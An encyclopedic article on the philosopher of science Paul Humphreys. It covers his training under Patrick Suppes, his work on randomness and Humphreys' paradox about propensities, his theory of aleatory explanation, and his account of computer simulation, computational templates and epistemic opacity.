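# Paul Humphreys, philosopher of science at the University of Virginia

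## Who was Paul Humphreys, and what was his career?

Paul Humphreys (1950–2022) was a British-born philosopher of science who taught at the University of Virginia from 1978 to 2021. Philosophers know him for an argument about chance now named after him, an early account of how computer simulation affects scientific knowledge, and a theory of emergence, in which something new arises from other things but is in some sense independent of them. He worked in several parts of the field that most philosophers take up one at a time, and his colleagues called him "one of the foremost philosophers of science of his time" in a memorial, the University of Virginia's *Paul Humphreys* (2022).

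Paul Humphreys worked on scientific explanation and empiricism for decades, and in the summers of 1991 and 1995 he ran a seminar for college teachers on explanation, empiricism and causation. Philosophers of science study science as a way of knowing, including what counts as evidence for a theory, what a model represents, and whether a theory's success is a reason to think it true. Explanation is an old problem in the field because it is hard to say in general what an explanation has that a good forecast lacks. Anyone can forecast a storm from a falling barometer, for example, but the barometer's fall does not explain the storm. Empiricists hold that knowledge of the world rests on experience, which in science means mostly observation and experiment, and they tend to distrust claims that go beyond what anyone could observe.

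### Sussex, Stanford and Patrick Suppes

Humphreys earned a B.Sc. in logic and physics at the University of Sussex in 1971. That year he won a fellowship from the English Speaking Union and a Fulbright-Hays travel award. He went on to Stanford University, where he earned an M.S. in statistics and an M.A. in philosophy in 1974 and a Ph.D. in philosophy in 1976. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists these degrees; *Paul Humphreys*, on the ranking site AcademicInfluence, wrongly lists all his degrees as coming from Notre Dame. He was also a research associate in Stanford's sociology department in the autumn of 1975. Before finishing his doctorate, he had worked in physics, logic, statistics and a social science, and his later books draw on all four.

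Humphreys's doctoral adviser was Patrick Suppes (1922–2014), according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online database of doctoral supervision. Its entry *Patrick Colonel Suppes* lists seventeen students, including Humphreys, the philosophers Ernest Adams and Raimo Tuomela, and the statistician Paul Holland.

Suppes came to Stanford in 1950 and belonged to the departments of philosophy, statistics, and psychology and the school of education. He had been an army meteorologist, and he once compared weather forecasting to economics because both fields must deal with a vast flow of data that no experiment produced (Stanford News, *Patrick Suppes, Stanford philosopher, scientist and Silicon Valley entrepreneur, dies at 92*, 2014). After the war he studied at Columbia University under Ernest Nagel, already a leading philosopher of science. Moulines, a philosopher who wrote a profile of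 Suppes, says Suppes wanted to write his thesis on putting mechanics into axiomatic form, but Nagel talked him into something "politically safer" for that department.

Philosophers associate Suppes with the method of stating a scientific theory by defining, in the language of set theory, the class of structures that satisfy it, instead of writing the theory out as sentences in a formal logic. According to Stanford University's philosophy department, he differed from other logicians in combining this kind of work with close study of the empirical sciences. His book *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1970) defines a cause, to a first approximation, as an earlier event that raises the probability of a later one. Humphreys' first book starts from much the same idea.

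Humphreys remained engaged with the work of his teacher, Patrick Suppes, for the rest of his life. He edited a three-volume collection on it, *Patrick Suppes: Scientific Philosopher* (1994), whose first volume is titled *Probability and Probabilistic Causality*. In 2012 he spoke at Stanford for Suppes' ninetieth birthday about "Models of Data", a paper Suppes had published fifty years earlier. In April 2016, after Suppes' death, he gave a talk of personal recollections to the American Philosophical Association and deposited a copy in the archives at Pittsburgh.

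### A first subject: randomness

Before Virginia hired him in 1978, Humphreys taught at UCLA, at California State University, Long Beach, and at the University of Arizona, according to his obituary at Dignity Memorial. In those years he worked on randomness. He published an article on it in 1977 and spoke on it at the 1978 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. That talk became *Is "Physical Randomness" Just Indeterminism in Disguise?* (1981), which shows what he had learned from Suppes and how he liked to argue.

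Humphreys set out to disprove a quick argument that randomness is a sign of indeterminism. According to the argument, someone with complete information could predict everything in a deterministic world, so whatever nobody can predict, including a random sequence, must be indeterministic. He thought that many people who wrote about quantum mechanics relied on something like this without spelling it out.

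To do that he needed exact definitions of determinism and randomness. For determinism he used one by the logician Richard Montague, under which a theory is deterministic if any two systems that obey it and are in the same state at one time are in the same state at all times. For randomness he used one that goes back to Richard von Mises and Alonzo Church. It applies to endless sequences of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s settles down to some limit. Such a sequence is random if no computable rule for picking out places in it, using only the earlier entries, gives a subsequence with a different limit. A gambler betting on the sequence could not improve the odds by using a computable rule to choose when to bet.

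Montague had conjectured that a deterministic theory could produce a sequence of this kind. Humphreys proved it by building one, using a technique from the mathematician Jean Ville. From a list of all the computable selection rules, he made a new family of rules such that exactly one new rule selects each place in the sequence. He then filled the places belonging to each new rule with 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Any original rule that keeps selecting forever picks out, apart from a finite number of entries, a combination of these alternating subsequences, so the share of 1s in its selection tends to one half. The theory fixes every entry, yet someone who knew the complete state of the system would still see random outputs.

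The theory fixes the entries by a rule that no computer program could carry out, and one may reasonably doubt that such a rule counts as a scientific theory. Humphreys called this a serious question and left it open. He also conceded that the von Mises–Church definition of randomness has flaws. His own sequence shows one of them, because its running share of 1s approaches one half from above and never falls below it, whereas the share of heads from a fair coin eventually would. The theorem therefore refutes the quick argument only for one precise but weak sense of "random".

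Humphreys also argued that, under nearly every definition of randomness, a system can be indeterministic without being random. Suppose a physicist prepares many systems in exactly the same state and measures each one, and the result is 0 every time except once, when it is 1. The systems are indeterministic, because two in the same state behaved differently, but nobody would call the sequence of results random. In another of his examples, the results come in ever longer blocks of 1s and 0s, so the share of 1s never settles, and it is doubtful that the outcomes have probabilities at all. A physicist can therefore find out that something is indeterministic without testing for randomness. Such tests instead check whether a particular hypothesis about the probabilities is right.

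Near the end of the paper, Humphreys turned to Suppes's set-theoretic method, which makes theories involving probability easy to state because set theory already supplies the mathematics. He cited Robert Solovay's result that some models of set theory contain no sequences that are random in certain strong senses. Anyone who wants to use those senses in physics will therefore have to examine the underlying set theory more closely. Humphreys added that he was urging caution, not criticizing the method. In a short passage in the middle of the paper, he also discussed why propensities (physical tendencies of a set-up to produce an outcome) may not be ordinary probabilities. He became known for the argument that grew out of that passage, now called Humphreys' paradox.

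### Four decades at Virginia

At Virginia he became associate professor in 1984, professor in 1991 and Commonwealth Professor, a senior named chair, in 2013. He chaired the philosophy department in 1996–97 and from 1999 to 2004. At various times he directed its undergraduate studies, graduate studies and graduate admissions, and he served for more than twenty years on the committee that supervised the university's cognitive science program. In a comment under Leiter Reports' *In Memoriam* (2022), a former colleague who had put together his promotion file recalled "impressive accounts of his teaching from his students". He retired in 2021 and was professor emeritus when he died in August 2022, although *In Memoriam* incorrectly says he taught until his death.

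Humphreys held several fellowships away from Virginia, which roughly followed his changing interests. He spent 1983–84 at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science, which made him an associate in 1995. The National Science Foundation gave him an award for 1984–85 to study what formal methods in the social sciences imply for the unity of the sciences. From 1989 he received grants for work on computer simulation. He held a research fellowship in Paris from the CNRS, the French national research organisation, from September 2005 to November 2006, and was a visiting professor at the École Normale Supérieure in June 2008. His other base in Paris was the Institut d'Histoire et de Philosophie des Sciences et des Techniques, where he spoke on propensities, simulation and emergence.

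The American Council of Learned Societies then gave him a fellowship for 2008–09. The abstract in ACLS's *Paul W. Humphreys* (2008) describes a general framework that would cover both philosophical and scientific theories of emergence and go "well beyond issues in the philosophy of mind", where philosophers had carried on much of their debate about emergence. The book came out in 2016.

Humphreys often lectured to audiences outside philosophy. He took part in a National Cancer Institute conference on causal inference in 2001, spoke on metaphors at the Santa Fe Institute in 2003, and lectured to the German Physical Society in 2012 on the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism that scientists have carried over into other fields. In 2014 he gave astrophysicists at the Carnegie Observatories in Pasadena a tutorial on emergence. He also lectured in China, India, Chile and Argentina, and sponsored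 many graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from abroad who came to Charlottesville to work with him. He had evidently thought about the difference between how philosophers and scientists work, since he titled a 2011 talk to the American Philosophical Association "The Solitary Philosopher and the Collaborating Scientist".

In his last decade, more of his collaboration was at Virginia, where he set up working groups with people from data science, economics and sociology. He became co-director of a Centre for the Study of Data and Knowledge in 2014 and of the Human and Machine Intelligence group in 2017. On his page at the philosophy video site Wi-Phi, *Paul Humphreys*, he listed deep learning first among his current interests, and causation, explanation and the philosophy of probability as past research. He marked his CV as revised in February 2016, but its latest entries are lectures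 in Beijing in September 2017, one of them on big data.

### Editor and officer

Humphreys did much of his work for the field as an editor. Journal editors pick referees, weigh their reports and decide what to print, so they have a say in which questions other people take up. Humphreys did this from 1990 to 1998 at *Synthese*, a large journal for the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of science. He also ran its book reviews from 1988 to 1998 and returned as area editor for general philosophy of science from 2007 to 2011. He was founding and executive editor of *Foundations of Science* from 1993 to 1998, and he served on the editorial board of *Philosophy of Science*, the journal of the Philosophy of Science Association, from 1991 to 2009.

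From 1999 he edited the book series Oxford Studies in the Philosophy of Science. He also edited *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Science* (2016). According to its description on PhilPeople, the handbook opens with broad overviews of general philosophy of science and of the computational, physical, biological, psychological and social sciences. The inclusion of computational science alongside physics and biology matches Humphreys' own view of its importance.

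He held office in both main American societies for his subject. He sat on the national board of the American Philosophical Association from 2007 to 2010 and chaired its committee on international cooperation. He was on the governing board of the Philosophy of Science Association from 1997 to 2001, and chaired its nominating committee in 1988–89 and its 1998 and 2004 essay prize competitions.

### Principal books

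The years are those of first publication. The University of Virginia's *Publications by Type* lists *The Chances of Explanation* under 2014, the year of a reissue.

- 1989: *The Chances of Explanation*, on causal explanation in the social, medical and physical sciences.
- 1994: *Patrick Suppes: Scientific Philosopher*, as editor.
- 1998: *The New Theory of Reference*, as editor with James Fetzer, on the disputed origins of a theory of how names refer to things.
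- 2004: *Extending Ourselves*, on computational science and what it means for empiricism.
- 2008: *Emergence: Contemporary Readings in Philosophy and Science*, as editor with Mark Bedau.
- 2011: *Models, Simulations, and Representations*, as editor with Cyrille Imbert.
- 2016: *Emergence: A Philosophical Account*.
- 2016: *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Science*, as editor.
- 2019: *Philosophical Papers*, a selection of fifteen of his articles.

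## What did he argue about chance, causes and explanation?

Humphreys began his work on chance by studying randomness. His 1977 article distinguished two reasons a philosopher might want a definition of randomness, and he repeated the distinction in his 1978 talk. The first is to repair the foundations of probability. If a probability is a frequency in a long sequence of results, philosophers must say which sequences qualify, and random ones are the obvious candidates. The second is to find an exact notion of disorder that could serve as a mark of indeterminism, a hope he attacked in the talk. He continued to work on the foundations of probability but came to prefer an account of chance that doesn't need random sequences.

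On that account a chance is a propensity, a tendency in the set-up itself. Karl Popper proposed the modern version to make sense of probability in quantum mechanics. Its appeal is that it gives chances to single cases, such as Ann's chance of catching influenza after an hour with an infected colleague. A frequency theorist must first put Ann into a group, and may get one figure for her as a nurse and another as a non-smoker. For a propensity theorist the chance belongs to Ann and her circumstances, whichever group she is placed in, much as a glass is fragile whether or not it ever falls.

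In 1978 Humphreys raised a doubt about propensities, arguing that they have a "causal force" that gives them a direction, while probabilities have no direction. He suggested that this might turn out to be the significant thing about propensities.

### The photon and the mirror

He developed the doubt into a proof in "Why Propensities Cannot Be Probabilities" (1985). The philosopher James Fetzer had already named the problem Humphreys' paradox. The proof is aimed at Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability. A doctor who knows how often a disease produces a symptom, and how common each is, can use the theorem to calculate how probable the disease is given the symptom.

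In the example, a source emits photons towards a half-silvered mirror. Some photons reach the mirror, and of those some pass through and others bounce off. Nothing settles in advance what a given photon will do. Every propensity in the argument belongs to the apparatus at a starting time, before the photon has reached anything. When Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, restated the argument in 2004, he gave it four assumptions:

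- The propensity to pass through, given that the photon reaches the mirror, is p, which is greater than 0.
- The propensity to reach the mirror is q, which is greater than 0 and less than 1.
- The propensity to pass through, given that the photon does not reach the mirror, is 0.
- The propensity to reach the mirror is q whether or not the photon later passes through. Humphreys called this principle CI, for conditional independence.

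If p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, the overall propensity to pass through is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, since photons that miss the mirror cannot pass through it. Bayes' theorem then gives the propensity to reach the mirror, given that the photon passes through, as (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 1. Principle CI gives it as 0.8, which contradicts that result.

The same problem arises if one uses the ordinary multiplication rule instead of Bayes' theorem. The propensity to reach the mirror and pass through is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if one starts from reaching. If one starts from passing through, CI makes it 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Other values of p and q also give conflicting results, as long as p is above 0 and q is below 1.

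Humphreys did not deny that someone who finds a photon on the far side of the mirror can be certain that it reached the mirror. But that certainty comes from evidence, whereas a propensity is supposed to be a tendency in the apparatus, and a photon's passing through the mirror cannot strengthen the earlier tendency that sent it there. Critics have mostly challenged the conditional independence assumption (CI), because the first three assumptions only describe the equipment.

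### Can a later event bear on an earlier one?

McCurdy (1996), in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities*, rejected CI outright. He argued that a photon must reach the mirror before the apparatus can transmit it, so the physical arrangement alone makes the disputed propensity 1, independently of the probability calculus. This treats a conditional propensity as a tendency of the initial set-up to produce both events together. Humphreys called this the co-production interpretation and credited it to the philosopher David Miller.

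Humphreys answered with another example, in which a detector completely surrounds a radioactive source and is shielded from all other radiation, but misses some of the particles. Radioactive decay is indeterministic, so nothing that happens before the emission could be a common cause of the emission and the detection. He concluded that detection makes no difference to the propensity for emission, and that CI is "evidently true" in this case.

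It is not clear that this works. McCurdy appealed to common causes, but the co-production interpretation can do without them. It needs only a set-up with no tendency to produce a detection without an emission, such as the shielded detector. On this interpretation, Humphreys defined conditional propensity as the propensity for both events divided by the propensity for the condition, and that ratio is again 1. Yet in his own table of interpretations, he marks CI as true for co-production.

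His other answer is better. The co-production interpretation preserves the mathematics by dividing one tendency of the initial set-up by another, but the quotient does not describe any effect of one event on the other. Exposure to influenza physically changes Ann's tendency to fall ill, and conditional propensities were supposed to describe changes of that kind. He wrote that defenders of co-production are committed to conditional probabilities "but only absolute propensities".

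Miller was replying to a different version of the paradox, in which the propensity for an earlier event given a later one is zero because causes do not work backwards. He thought the puzzle came from misreading "given that", which means supposing, at the starting time, that the later event is going to happen. This leaves open what happens in between. Humphreys thought this a powerful reply to the zero version, and also to Peter Milne's version, in which the value must be 0 or 1 because the past is already fixed. But he said it does not answer the original, since CI sets the value at q. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, whose view is close to Miller's, holds that each set-up has its own probability function, from which ordinary conditional probabilities can be calculated. For example, the propensity of a die toss to give a 2, conditional on its giving an even number, is the propensity for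 a 2 divided by the propensity for an even number.

Miller and Schwarz show how to assign conditional chances to a set-up without contradiction, but it is still disputed whether those numbers measure a tendency, and Humphreys' argument holds only if they do not.

Donald Gillies instead gave up single-case propensities. For him, a propensity belongs to repeatable conditions and is a tendency to produce certain frequencies in a long run. In his example, one machine makes 800 frisbees a day, 1% of them defective, and another makes 200 a day, 2% of them defective. The first therefore makes 8 defective frisbees and the second makes 4, so the probability that a defective frisbee came from the first machine is 2/3. Gillies took this to mean that if someone repeats the day's production many times, selecting one frisbee each time, about two thirds of the defective frisbees selected will be from the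 first machine. This interpretation doesn't require a propensity that runs backwards in time. Humphreys accepted that the solution was objective, but it brings back the choice of a reference class, which propensities were meant to get rid of.

Mauricio Suárez blames the paradox on an assumption he calls the identity thesis, that propensities and objective probabilities are the same thing. In *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* (2014), he argues that Gillies' theory also depends on this thesis and is therefore defeated by a variant of the paradox. In *Propensities and pragmatism*, he draws on the American pragmatist Charles Peirce for a conception of propensity that does not assume it. On Suárez's account, a propensity labels a whole probability function rather than appearing as a condition inside one. The function for the photon apparatus can then obey Bayes' theorem without the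 value of 1 representing a backward tendency.

Another way to avoid the paradox is to change the axioms of probability. Alfréd Rényi's 1955 system starts from conditional probabilities but does not require one for every possible condition, so a theorist can deny that backward propensities exist. Lyon, in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, agrees that this resolves the original paradox but argues that a more general form of it remains.

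Humphreys returned to the dispute in a postscript in *Philosophical Papers* (2019). He discussed Gillies, Suárez and Miller, among others, and gave reasons for keeping single-case propensities. He also argued that the primary approach to propensities with no condition attached is one he called temporal evolution, in which a propensity has an initial value that changes as events occur. Once the photon has reached the mirror or missed it, later events cannot change that value, so CI holds on this approach.

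His view of probability theory shifted somewhat. In 1985 he had tentatively suggested that the theory is contingent and that the facts might show it to be wrong about chance. In the postscript he distinguished the mathematics from its use as a model of the world. When a piece of mathematics fits the phenomena badly, scientists use a different piece instead of revising the first. This seems right. Scientists may have to stop using Bayes' theorem to describe propensities because of how photons behave, but the theorem would still be correct as mathematics.

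The argument continues. Laggner (2026), in *Propensities Without Magnitudes*, treats the identity thesis as refuted, partly by Humphreys' paradox, and asks what the strength of a propensity could be if it is not a probability. Rani Lill Anjum and Stephen Mumford hold that this strength is a real quantity with no upper limit, since a power can be stronger than it needs to be to bring about its effect. Laggner objects that they do not clearly link this quantity to probabilities, and sides with Suárez, whose account, on Laggner's reading, has no degrees of propensity. Some physicists accept Humphreys' conclusion. *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026) cites him for the point that ordinary conditional probabilities cannot represent propensities, and uses propensities to describe a branching set of possible futures.

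### "Because" and "despite"

If causes strengthen and weaken propensities, an explanation of a chance event can name the causes that did so. Humphreys called this aleatory explanation, from the Latin word for dice, and set out the basic theory in a 1981 paper. *Aleatory Explanations Expanded* (1983) extended the theory, and *The Chances of Explanation* (1989) developed it at length and also interpreted the causal modelling techniques that social scientists use.

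In an essay of the same year, Humphreys gives the example of Albert, a man who dies of plague. According to Humphreys, in *Scientific Explanation*, the plague bacillus kills between 50 and 90 percent of the people it infects if they are untreated, and antibiotics such as tetracycline reduce that to between 5 and 10 percent. Albert took tetracycline and died anyway. The infection is a contributing cause of his death because it raised the chance of it, and the drug is a counteracting cause because it lowered the chance. Albert died because of the plague, despite the tetracycline, and it would be absurd to say that he died because of both.

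Humphreys gave explanations of chance events a standard form, "X because Y, despite Z". For example, a patient died because of an infection, despite treatment with tetracycline. Y must list at least one contributing cause, while Z can be empty. Strictly speaking, only the infection explains the death, but mentioning the tetracycline helps us understand how the death came about, because it shows what the infection had to overcome. Analyses that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened have no place for the tetracycline. *Probabilistic Causality and Multiple Causation* claims that one advantage of a probabilistic approach is that it can handle several causes at once.

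Albert's case is a problem for Carl Hempel's account of explanation, which dominated the field in the mid-twentieth century. For Hempel, an explanation is an argument, and when the law is statistical, the argument must make the event highly probable. Treated patients survive at least nine times in ten, so an argument from Albert's infection and treatment would lead us to expect his recovery. Wesley Salmon had persuaded many philosophers that improbable events have explanations too. In his early account, one explains an event by citing the probabilities and the statistically relevant factors, including those that lower its chance. Humphreys agreed with Salmon about improbable events, but he wanted to separate the causes that raise an event's chance from those that lower it, and to leave out the probability.

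Humphreys gave two reasons for leaving the probability out of an explanation. One is that almost nobody knows the true figure. Suppose a heavy smoker dies of lung cancer. The exact chance of that death also depends on cosmic rays from Alpha Centauri, something inherited from a great-great-grandfather and particles from a smokestack in Salem, Oregon. If an explanation has to state the correct probability, omitting any of these makes it false. If it only has to name causes, "because of the smoking" is true, and it stays true when someone adds the smokestack. He compared this with the distinction in English law between the truth and the whole truth.

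His other reason is that the probability figure adds nothing to an explanation, even when an investigator has cited all the causes. Those causes fix the propensity, and beyond them only sheer chance remains, which "explains nothing".

The first reason is the stronger one. It fits how research proceeds. Doctors who noticed clusters of rare illnesses in 1981 were right to say later that a retrovirus explained them, though they had not found every factor that affected a patient's risk. It also makes some disputes less serious. Humphreys pointed out that several explanations of why the Confederacy lost the American Civil War may all be true, and historians who think they disagree about which is correct may instead disagree about which cause mattered most. He conceded that judging how much each cause contributed requires assessing how much it changed the propensity for the outcome, so historians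 who compare causes still need some idea of the numbers left out of the explanation.

### Where the account is open to attack

The philosopher James Woodward reviewed *The Chances of Explanation* in 1993 and published a 22-page review article on it in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1994. The theory's test for being a cause is open to objection. Humphreys took from John Stuart Mill the idea that a genuine cause has its effect whatever the other circumstances, so a contributing cause must raise the chance of the effect in every setting. Few everyday causes do this. A drug that saves most patients may kill the few who are allergic to it, and by this test it is then not a counteracting cause of death in general.

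Humphreys, following Mill, answered that the real cause in such cases is the drug together with some further factor. This is consistent, but it makes true explanations harder to find than the plague example suggests. A doctor who cites the drug alone may be wrong because of an undiscovered allergy. Humphreys admitted that we can never be certain that no such factor exists, but he regarded this as a limit on our knowledge that has no bearing on what causes are.

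Another difficulty is what to compare a cause with. Yuichi Amitani examines this part of the book in *ポール・ハンフリーズの確率因果の理論* ("Paul Humphreys' Theory of Probabilistic Causation"). If moderate smoking raises the chance of cancer, we need to know what it raises the chance from. Humphreys compared the cause with a "neutral state", which for cigarettes is plainly none. Comparing it with everyone who does not smoke moderately would group people who never smoke with people who smoke forty a day, and the answer would depend on the proportion of each. The neutral state is much less obvious for blood pressure or body temperature, because no living person has none. If a doctor has to choose a normal value, the choice could reflect the doctor's interests, and Humphreys wanted explanations that do not depend on anyone's interests.

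In another postscript in *Philosophical Papers*, he argued for restricting probabilistic causation to cases where single-case propensities are present. This ties his theory of explanation closely to his theory of chance. The mortality figures in the plague example are frequencies in groups of patients, and they would be the same if hidden differences between patients settled every case in advance. Albert's death therefore counts as probabilistic causation in this stricter sense only if his survival was really a matter of chance.

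## How did he come to study computational science, and what did he argue about it?

Outside the philosophy of probability, Humphreys is best known for his work on computational science, the use of computers to apply and explore scientific models that people cannot work through unaided. How he came to the subject has to be inferred from his grants and papers, which show what he worked on and when, but seldom why.

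Humphreys probably came to computational science through the social sciences. In 1984–85, the National Science Foundation funded his study of formal methods in those fields and the unity of science. Philosophers who defend the unity of science have often hoped to derive the laws of the other sciences from physics. Formal methods suggest a looser kind of unity, because an economist and a biologist can use the same equations even if neither subject reduces to the other. Humphreys later argued for a similar unity in computational science.

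In 1989 the National Science Foundation gave Humphreys $19,933 to study computer simulation over two summers. According to the grant abstract, he wanted to find out how far existing accounts of scientific method could accommodate simulation. He planned to start with physics and astronomy, especially models that use Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity using random numbers. For example, if someone scatters grains at random over a square, the share that lands in the largest circle that fits inside is roughly π/4, so counting the grains gives an estimate of π. Humphreys had already written about randomness, so this was a natural place to start. He would then turn to social science models and ask when data are enough to determine a model's unknown quantities.

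The grant supported a paper for a symposium at the Philosophy of Science Association's 1990 meeting. In *Computer Simulations*, Humphreys (1991) began by complaining that philosophers had paid most attention to computers that imitate human thinking. Most of the high-level computing power in science went into the apparently duller job of solving equations. Engineers had built many early British and American computers to do this for ballistics and for the fluid dynamics needed for atomic weapons.

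Humphreys wrote about "numerical experimentation" for his 1994 collection on Suppes, and in 1998 he ran two conferences on modelling with William Wimsatt, a philosopher at the University of Chicago. According to the National Science Foundation abstract for the conferences, they planned to have working modellers explain what mattered in their fields, and hoped to build an American research community with links to Europe. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Eric Schliesser, who learned of Humphreys' work from Wimsatt, calls him one of the "unsung heroes" of philosophy's turn to simulation. Humphreys published "Computational Models" in 2002 and the book *Extending Ourselves* in 2004.

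### Equations that nobody can solve on paper

In 1990 Humphreys offered a working definition of a computer simulation as any method that uses a computer to explore the properties of mathematical models "where analytic methods are not available". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) quotes this definition. An analytic method produces a formula. If a rabbit population grows by 10% a month, for instance, a formula gives its size after any number of months.

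Adding foxes makes this much harder. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey, each population affects the growth of the other. With R rabbits, F foxes and some invented numbers, the equations might be:

- change in rabbits per month = 0.1R − 0.004RF
- change in foxes per month = 0.0002RF − 0.1F

No formula built from ordinary functions gives R and F at every future time, but a computer can work forward in small steps. Suppose there are 1,000 rabbits and 20 foxes. The rabbits are increasing by 100 − 80 = 20 a month and the foxes by 4 − 2 = 2, so after one month there are about 1,020 rabbits and 22 foxes. Repeating the calculation with the new numbers gives 1,032 rabbits and 24 foxes after two months, and in the fourth month the rabbits begin to decline. The answers are slightly wrong because the program holds the rates of change fixed for a whole month. Shorter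 steps reduce the error but require more arithmetic.

Humphreys argued that even fairly simple models need this treatment, and that new mathematical techniques often drive progress in science, so knowing the right theory is not enough. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) gave the example of chemists who want to know the energy levels of a molecule. Their basic theory is quantum mechanics, but they can calculate the levels directly from it only for the smallest molecules. For larger ones, they choose approximations partly according to what their computers can handle.

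Humphreys' 1990 definition of simulation is too narrow, since scientists also run simulations when they could solve the equations by other means. In 2004 he replaced it with one that requires a physical machine to produce solutions through a process in time. On this view, code is not a simulation until someone runs it. He also separated the calculation, which he called the core simulation, from the way the machine presents the results. A table and an animation may contain the same numbers, but people can understand the animation much more easily.

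### Extending the senses, extending mathematics

In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) compared computers with scientific instruments. Just as a microscope lets people detect things their eyes cannot, a computer lets them use mathematics they could not work through on paper. He concluded that empiricists should stop treating human abilities as the ultimate standard of knowledge. He thought the line between what people can observe and what they can only infer moves as instruments improve, so the limit of unaided vision is a poor place to draw it.

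Humphreys used what he called the overlap argument to explain why people can trust an instrument where the senses cannot check it. Ariga (有賀, 2009), in *書評：Extending ourselves*, a Japanese review of the book, illustrates the argument with X-rays. The bones in an X-ray match those that surgeons and anatomists find when they cut a body open, which justifies relying on X-rays where nobody has cut. Humphreys applied the same reasoning to computers. A modeller first checks that a program reproduces solutions known from analytic methods, and then uses it on equations that have no such solutions.

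Ariga found this too simple. He wanted to know why we should believe the picture of the world that instruments and computers give us, and thought Humphreys had hardly answered. The objection has some force, because agreement in the cases people can check supports the other cases only if the method works the same way in both. A program that handles smooth, slow changes well may fail on turbulent ones. Modellers have further checks, such as making the steps smaller to see whether the results settle down. But that tests whether the computer is solving the equations properly, and the equations themselves may be wrong.

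The overlap argument also gives human abilities a larger role than Humphreys' slogan suggests. On this account, knowledge can extend beyond human abilities, but its justification still starts with them. Trust in the X-ray begins with bones people can see, and trust in the program begins with equations people can solve.

### Computational templates

In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin modeled how wages and employment rise and fall, using equations of the same form as the predator–prey equations in biology. Humphreys used the term "computational template" for a solvable form that scientists can reuse in this way. He argued that templates were replacing the traditional divisions between sciences, since researchers who share a template may have more methods in common than those in the same department.

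A template is one of six parts of what he called a computational model. The others are the assumptions used to construct the template, a set of corrections to it, an interpretation of its symbols, an initial justification for using it, and a way of presenting the output. The construction assumptions and the corrections matter most to his argument. Someone who builds the rabbit and fox model assumes, among other things, that rabbits never run out of food and that foxes eat only rabbits. If real rabbits stop multiplying when they become crowded, the modeller already knows which assumption is wrong and can add a term that slows population growth as their numbers rise. This differs from adjusting the equation until it fits the data, because the modeller knew beforehand why the model might fail and how to correct it.

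Humphreys therefore objected to treating templates as ready-made, an attitude he called the "no-ownership perspective". Someone who has only the finished equation cannot tell which parts the modeller took seriously and which were simplifications.

He used this point in the dispute over scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe. Different theories can lead to the same equation, which is a difficulty for realists. The diffusion equation, for instance, can be derived by treating heat as something that flows from hot places to cold ones and is never lost, or by treating particles as wandering at random, so its success cannot show which account is right. Humphreys accepted that modellers usually build templates from general ingredients, such as conservation laws and approximations, without relying on one particular theory.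 He proposed a selective realism, in which only some elements of a template correspond to parts of the real system. In the example above, R stands for the number of rabbits, but the computer's exact figure after two months is 1,032.24, and the 0.24 does not correspond to anything in the real population.

Ariga thought the account of how scientists build and alter templates was valuable but the defence of selective realism insufficient. That seems fair, because a template's history shows what a modeller meant each part to represent, but showing that the thing exists takes separate evidence. The question of existence is pressing when a symbol stands for something that nobody has detected by other means.

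### Explanation and agent-based models

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Thagard praised the book but suspected that it underrates explanation compared with prediction. In his review, *Extending Ourselves*, Thagard pointed out that psychologists and neuroscientists use computers mainly to show how a proposed mechanism could produce what they observe. Evolutionary biologists also explain a great deal while predicting little. Thagard added that computation has a larger role in the study of the mind than in physics, because many researchers think that brains compute, while nobody thinks that a planet computes its orbit.

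This is a surprising weakness in a philosopher who had spent years working on explanation, though Thagard called his point a supplement to the book, not a correction. Humphreys did address the matter to some extent. He held that a simple mechanism in a model helps people understand a system only if they have good reason to think the mechanism corresponds to something real in it.

That condition made him wary of agent-based models, in which a programmer gives many simulated individuals simple rules and watches what happens. In a well-known example by Thomas Schelling, individuals represented by squares of two colours move around a board according to how many neighbours of their own colour they want. Even mild preferences produce complete segregation. This doesn't show that real cities became segregated in that way, since other rules might produce the same pattern. Thagard shared this worry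 about many economic models and recommended more realistic agents.

Ariga thought Humphreys was inconsistent, because agent-based models extend human abilities too, and if their simplicity is a reason for doubt, the same doubt should apply to models built on templates. By 2009 Humphreys called the book's brief treatment of agent-based models "a major deficiency". He now stressed that they can produce large-scale patterns that nobody could find without running the simulation. He also built one in which people who do not simply maximize their own gains sometimes do better than people who do.

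### Epistemic opacity

*Extending Ourselves* also introduced the idea that later writers have taken up most, epistemic opacity. The 2009 paper distinguishes two forms of it:

- A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when, at t, X does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X exactly when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every such element.

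Both definitions depend on who X is, but only ordinary opacity also depends on the time. The book had used a single term for both. Humphreys did not say in general which elements are relevant, because that depends on the process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

Suppose Maria runs the rabbit and fox program for ten simulated years, in monthly steps, without looking at the code. The process is opaque to her at first. She then reads the code and checks all 240 new population figures by hand, so it is no longer opaque to her, although it still is to a colleague who has only seen the graph. The process was never essentially opaque, because Maria could learn every step.

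Now suppose she divides the countryside into a million squares and has the computer update each one every simulated minute. Simulating ten years takes about five trillion updates. Checking one a second, without sleep, would take her more than 160,000 years. No human could know all the steps, so the process is essentially opaque to her and everyone else, however good the documentation, though it might not be opaque to some other kind of agent.

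Humphreys held that this was new. Before the 1940s, he wrote, theoretical science could not automate the path from theory to application in a way that made parts of it completely inaccessible to people. He saw a parallel with large research projects in which no single person understands everything, but thought the sources of opacity were very different. Schliesser gives an example that supports him. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of huge mathematical tables among many workers, most of whom understood only their own step, but a leading mathematician could still, in principle, check the whole process.

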